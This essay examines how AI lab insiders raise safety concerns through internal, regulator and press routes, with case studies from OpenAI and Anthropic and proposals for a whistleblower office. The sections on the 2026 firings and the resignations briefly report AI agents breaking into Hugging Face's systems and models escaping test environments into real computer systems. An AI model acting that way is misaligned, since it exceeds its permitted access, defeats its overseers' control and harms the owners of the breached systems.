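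At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to have some moral motive, and at least ten seemed to hold a grudge. Even if all four unclear cases involved a grudge and no moral motive, at least six people seemed to have both. Observers would therefore be wrong to infer from a whistleblower's anger at her employer that she doesn't care about the danger. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to guard against flattering self-descriptions, but they still had to infer motives from public sources.

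Their ten recommendations include a ban on retaliation, anonymous reporting with good cybersecurity, enough staff to process reports, and publicity so that potential whistleblowers know the office exists. At least 40 per cent of the people in the sample were discouraged by doubts that anyone would act. The SEC's programme shows how much work an office might face. It received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Critics put its team at only 30 to 50 people.

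Beri and Baker also want to pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps more than the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent because AI employees have so much to lose. Sayidali and colleagues describe one researcher who risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. The penalty needed to make up for a loss like that is:

penalty = loss / (reward share × chance of success)

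With a 30 per cent share and certain success, the required penalty is about $6.7 million. With a one-in-four chance of success, it is about $27 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a reward based on a single Californian penalty would be far too small to persuade someone to report if money was their main obstacle.

Rewards could also reduce public sympathy for whistleblowers, because a payment of several million dollars would make it easy for the company to suggest that they acted out of self-interest. But only one of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample may have acted for a financial reward alone. An investigator with the power to demand the test records also doesn't need to know whether Owen hopes to be paid.

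The larger difficulty is that Beri and Baker designed their office to uncover breaches of AI regulations. If a company creates a danger without breaking a rule, it pays no penalty, so the whistleblower has no penalty to share in. To take a report like Owen's, an office would need permission to receive warnings about lawful dangers and some power to examine them, such as the right to have government testers repeat an evaluation.

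Their last recommendation, a body that advises people before they report, might help insiders soonest, because it would not have to wait for Congress to decide which AI risks are illegal. An adviser could tell Owen to read his company's published safety framework first. If the framework promises a complete escape test, he has a violation to report to the Attorney General. If it doesn't, he should find out whether he counts as a covered employee before he tells anyone.

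## What happened when AI lab insiders used each route

Six cases since 2023 show what happened to AI lab insiders who used the internal, regulator and press routes. Five mainly concern OpenAI, so the cases are a better guide to that company than to the industry.

| Case | Route | What the insiders disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2023 | Internal, up to the board | Weaknesses in OpenAI's security |
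| Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" letter, 2024 | Public | Restrictive contracts, and a general warning about AI |
| Complaint about OpenAI's contracts, 2024 | Regulator, then the press | Contract terms |
| OpenAI safety executive, January 2026 | Internal | Objections to a product launch |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Public | A general warning about AI |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, October 2026 | Contact with outside safety groups, then an open letter | Disputed; later, their account of why OpenAI fired them |

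Journalists may call Owen a whistleblower whether he says that colleagues cut a test short or resigns and says that AI companies are moving too fast. The test records will show whether the first claim is true, but no record can settle the second, and he may not have revealed anything confidential by making it.

### Two warnings inside OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models and research. In a podcast interview in June 2024, he said he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few senior managers, most of whom called it helpful. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. They pressed the managers about security, and the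 personnel department gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said the "leak" was a document of safety ideas that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details, and that such sharing was normal at the time. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, qualified these details with "at least according to Leopold". OpenAI told the *New York Times* that his concerns did not lead to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

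Aschenbrenner went to his superiors and then to the board, the order De George recommends. This did little for his reputation at first because nobody outside OpenAI knew about it. The first news stories, such as one in Silicon UK, were about OpenAI firing researchers over alleged leaks. He told the public about the memo two months later. If his account is right, the memo led directors to ask about security. OpenAI also appointed a former head of the National Security Agency to its board that June, but there is no evidence that the memo was a reason.

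The second internal case is harder to judge. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised, and that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She flatly denies this. In its headline, the *Wall Street Journal* described her as having opposed "adult mode", a planned feature for erotic conversations, and as having been fired for sexual discrimination. Someone who read only the headline would not have learned that she denied the accusation.

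Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. To see why, suppose 500 employees of a company object to something on safety grounds in one year, and the company fires five of them within two months for unrelated misconduct. If it also fires five others in retaliation and gives similar reasons, outsiders see ten cases that look alike, each with a 50% chance of being retaliation. If it retaliates against only one person, the chance falls to one in six. Observers therefore can't infer much from the timing of a dismissal unless they also know how the company treats everyone else who objects.

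### Contracts that anyone could read

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The news site Vox reported on these agreements in May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known that departure papers threatened people's equity. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' shares. The company dropped the threat and released former staff from the agreements.

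Few disclosures by AI insiders have produced such a clear change so quickly. Reporters could read the contracts, and OpenAI, which says it welcomes debate, would have found them awkward to defend in public. But Kokotajlo's wider worry, that OpenAI would not handle very powerful AI responsibly, was a forecast that the company could dispute for years.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymously, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI could cause serious harm, even human extinction, and that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies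 not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is close to the most common view in a 2012 poll of Britons, that the media should be a last resort. The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous process first once it existed, but thought they should be free to go to the public until then.

Coverage was mostly respectful. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) described the signatories as insiders and noted Altman's retreat over equity. But the letter contained few specifics, an omission Platformer raised in its headline, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* People who say a contract stops them from explaining the danger may be telling the truth, but observers then have to take the danger on trust. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was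 crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. That autumn, it published its policy on raising concerns.

A month after the letter, the *Washington Post* reported that unnamed OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. They said the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any right to a whistleblower reward. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding reports to the agency. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' rights to make such reports, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure papers.

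The complainants' anonymity probably did little to weaken their complaint, because the SEC could demand the agreements and read them. But the SEC keeps its inquiries confidential. The public therefore learned of the complaint from the newspaper, which got it from Senator Grassley's office, and had no finding on whether the complaint was right.

Former employees addressed officials more openly in April 2025. They joined law professors and others in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. According to Fortune, they argued that the plan threatened OpenAI's charitable purpose and would take away the two offices' power to oversee it. They disclosed no secrets, since they could make this argument from OpenAI's founding documents. The company replied that its board had been clear about strengthening the nonprofit.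 The next month it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had made the decision after talking to civic leaders and the two offices. Elon Musk was also suing to stop the plan, so it is hard to say how much the former employees contributed.

### A resignation that revealed no secret

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026).

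Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular act. He said in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. The Axios headline nevertheless called him a whistleblower, while the Associated Press and Reuters called him a researcher.

Neither the Axios interview nor the Associated Press story mentions an earlier internal report by Coxon. Observers may not have cared, because the usual reasons for reporting internally first hardly apply to a warning like his. A compliance office can look for missing test data, but it can't stop a race between companies. Coxon also didn't accuse a named colleague who might turn out to be innocent.

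Coxon had to answer an unusual suspicion about his motives. People usually suspect someone who denounces their employer of wanting to damage it. An AI researcher who says the technology could soon overpower humanity may also seem to be advertising it, since investors might pay more for a company with such a powerful product. He wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

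This is the kind of evidence that Kumar and Santoro's harm test requires, because Coxon gave up something valuable and observers could understand what it was. It doesn't remove the suspicion entirely, because he still had equity in OpenAI, which would also rise in value if his warning made AI look more valuable. But he accused OpenAI as well, and campaigning for tighter rules would be an unlikely way to raise its share price.

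Anthropic did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, but several of its staff responded in public. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog, paddo (2026) reported that chief executive Dario Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon but also set out a plan under which Anthropic would keep developing AI.

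Employers usually dispute a whistleblower's facts or question their character. In this case, senior people at the company confirmed much of the warning and disagreed mainly about what to do. Readers who distrusted Coxon could get nearly the same warning from Hubinger, who still worked there. This confirmation probably added more to the warning's credibility than anything Coxon could say about himself, although readers who saw the warning as advertising might have thought Hubinger was advertising too.

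Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that the political response was broader than after earlier warnings by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and that it drew in lawmakers who seldom take a strong position on AI. Democrats led the calls for new rules, joined by a smaller number of Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency".

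New York City's council speaker asked Coxon to testify on 5 October at a hearing with representatives of the large AI companies. One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the fines recovered, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon could not have claimed such a reward, because he had reported no violation.

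### Fired after contact with outside safety groups

Around the time of that hearing, three people who had worked on safety at OpenAI were deciding how to respond to their dismissal. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it reviewed how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident and on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had managed safety programmes.

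The *Wall Street Journal* reported the firings on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to early reports, the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. She also quotes Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who declined to take a firm view because he didn't know what the three had shared or with whom. Bullock knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

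On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to three bodies that oversee or advise OpenAI on safety, so it was an internal report as well as a public one. They denied leaking to the press and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that company policy on the Hugging Face investigation was still changing as they worked, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

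Each of them also described the reason the company gave. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She had access to that inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove that access, and says she reported her mistake within minutes.

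OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a public reply to the letter, the company said it had investigated thoroughly and found that the three had broken clear policies.

The company has not published enough detail for outsiders to choose between the two accounts. Some of the disagreement could be settled, because OpenAI's IT records should show whether Wang asked for her access to end, and the executive would know when she reported the email. Korbak's conversation will be harder to prove because nobody gave him the reason in writing. Both sides could also be partly right. If the rules were changing every week, someone could break the latest version while doing what a manager had approved a month earlier.

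Two articles published on 9 October gave both versions, but their headlines led with different ones. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) led with the former employees' criticism, whereas CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* led with the company's defence. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who support AI whistleblowers, treated the firings as proof that voluntary oversight doesn't work. Its argument is strongest on timing, because Altman had publicly praised the idea of giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" less than three weeks before the news of the firings.

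The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, in mid-November the company announced agreements with METR and three other groups. But Altman had made his promise before their letter, and the company might have kept it without the letter. The three had also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups. Owen would need such rules before he volunteered anything to outside evaluators, since even the person whose job was to talk to an evaluator says he lost that job over how he did it.

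### Why the cases can't rank the routes

The 2026 resignations show that the route may explain little of the response to a disclosure. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February with warnings about risk. Coxon did much the same in September and got a larger response from politicians. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. People who had read about those incidents had a reason to believe Coxon that they did not have in February.

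Aschenbrenner and Korbak both worked on safety at OpenAI, and both say they got into trouble over what they had shared with outsiders as part of their ordinary work. The first stories in 2024 were about alleged leakers, whereas in 2026 a congressman was calling the dismissed researchers whistleblowers within days. The accusations were similar, but by 2026 the public knew about METR and about OpenAI's runaway agents.

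The insiders also differed in what they gave up or risked. Coxon gave up shares he had not yet earned, the unnamed SEC complainants risked exposure, and the former employees who wrote to the attorneys general had no job left to lose. Observers would have had good reason to judge them differently even if they had all used the same route.

AIWI found a more regular pattern in six cases where the AI whistleblower's name is public. In all six, the person tried internal channels first and then went outside, and the company changed something afterwards. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the sequence works, because nobody learns the employee's name when a manager quietly fixes or buries a problem, so those cases are missing from the sample. AIWI also counts small changes, as in one case where the company updated some safety features but the product stayed on the market.

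Sympathetic coverage also doesn't show that the public believed anyone. The blog post about Coxon reported that he had drawn 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the researcher Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. But some of those views came from people who thought Coxon was ridiculous, and many people will have seen the posts more than once.

### What polls can add

Polls about AI are much easier to find than polls about employees who warn of it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Many people were therefore ready to take a warning like Coxon's seriously, but these answers don't show whether they trusted him or would want the law to protect him. He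 had spoken three weeks earlier, so the figures also don't show how much he influenced people's fears and how much they were already afraid.

The same poll suggests that Americans are more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself. An insider who warns that a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers may therefore be taken more seriously than one who warns that the model could escape, even if their evidence is equally good.

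Pollsters could measure belief directly. They could tell respondents that an employee says an AI company cut a safety test short and that the company denies it, then ask whom they believe. One random third would read that the employee told the company's board, one third a government agency, and one third a newspaper. By the same rule as for the proposed Dr Bauer experiment, detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two groups, when about half of people believe the employee, would take this many people in each:

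n ≈ 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 400

A poll of 1,200 adults would therefore be enough, which is fewer than ComRes or YouGov asked about whistleblowing in general.

### What lab staff know about their own channels

Whether staff know an internal channel exists should affect how harshly observers judge an insider for skipping it. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said they were not well informed about the procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Others expected a report to achieve nothing, or to make their work harder.

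Such interviews can show what discourages people but not how many feel that way, because people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing group. A better hotline alone wouldn't solve the problem suggested by the last quotation. If asking how to report a concern makes an employee look like they have one, staff need to be able to read the policy without asking.

AIWI's *AI labs’ internal channels* examined what seven leading labs have disclosed about their reporting channels and found wide differences in what staff can report, how much the company protects them and how independent the review is. An employee who moves between labs, as Coxon did, can't assume the new lab's channel works like the old one's.

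AIWI has also invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey. Since it can't ask for names, AIWI plans to check that respondents are genuine by looking at how they reached the survey, how they move through it, and whether they can answer questions that only lab insiders would find easy.

These checks may keep out impostors, but they can't make the sample representative. If 20 per cent of lab staff distrusted their internal channel, and those staff were three times as likely as their colleagues to answer the survey, 43 per cent of respondents would report distrusting it. A company could get a more reliable figure by inviting all its staff through an outside pollster and publishing the response rate. At least one company seems unlikely to do this. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI says an AI company sent it a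 cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.
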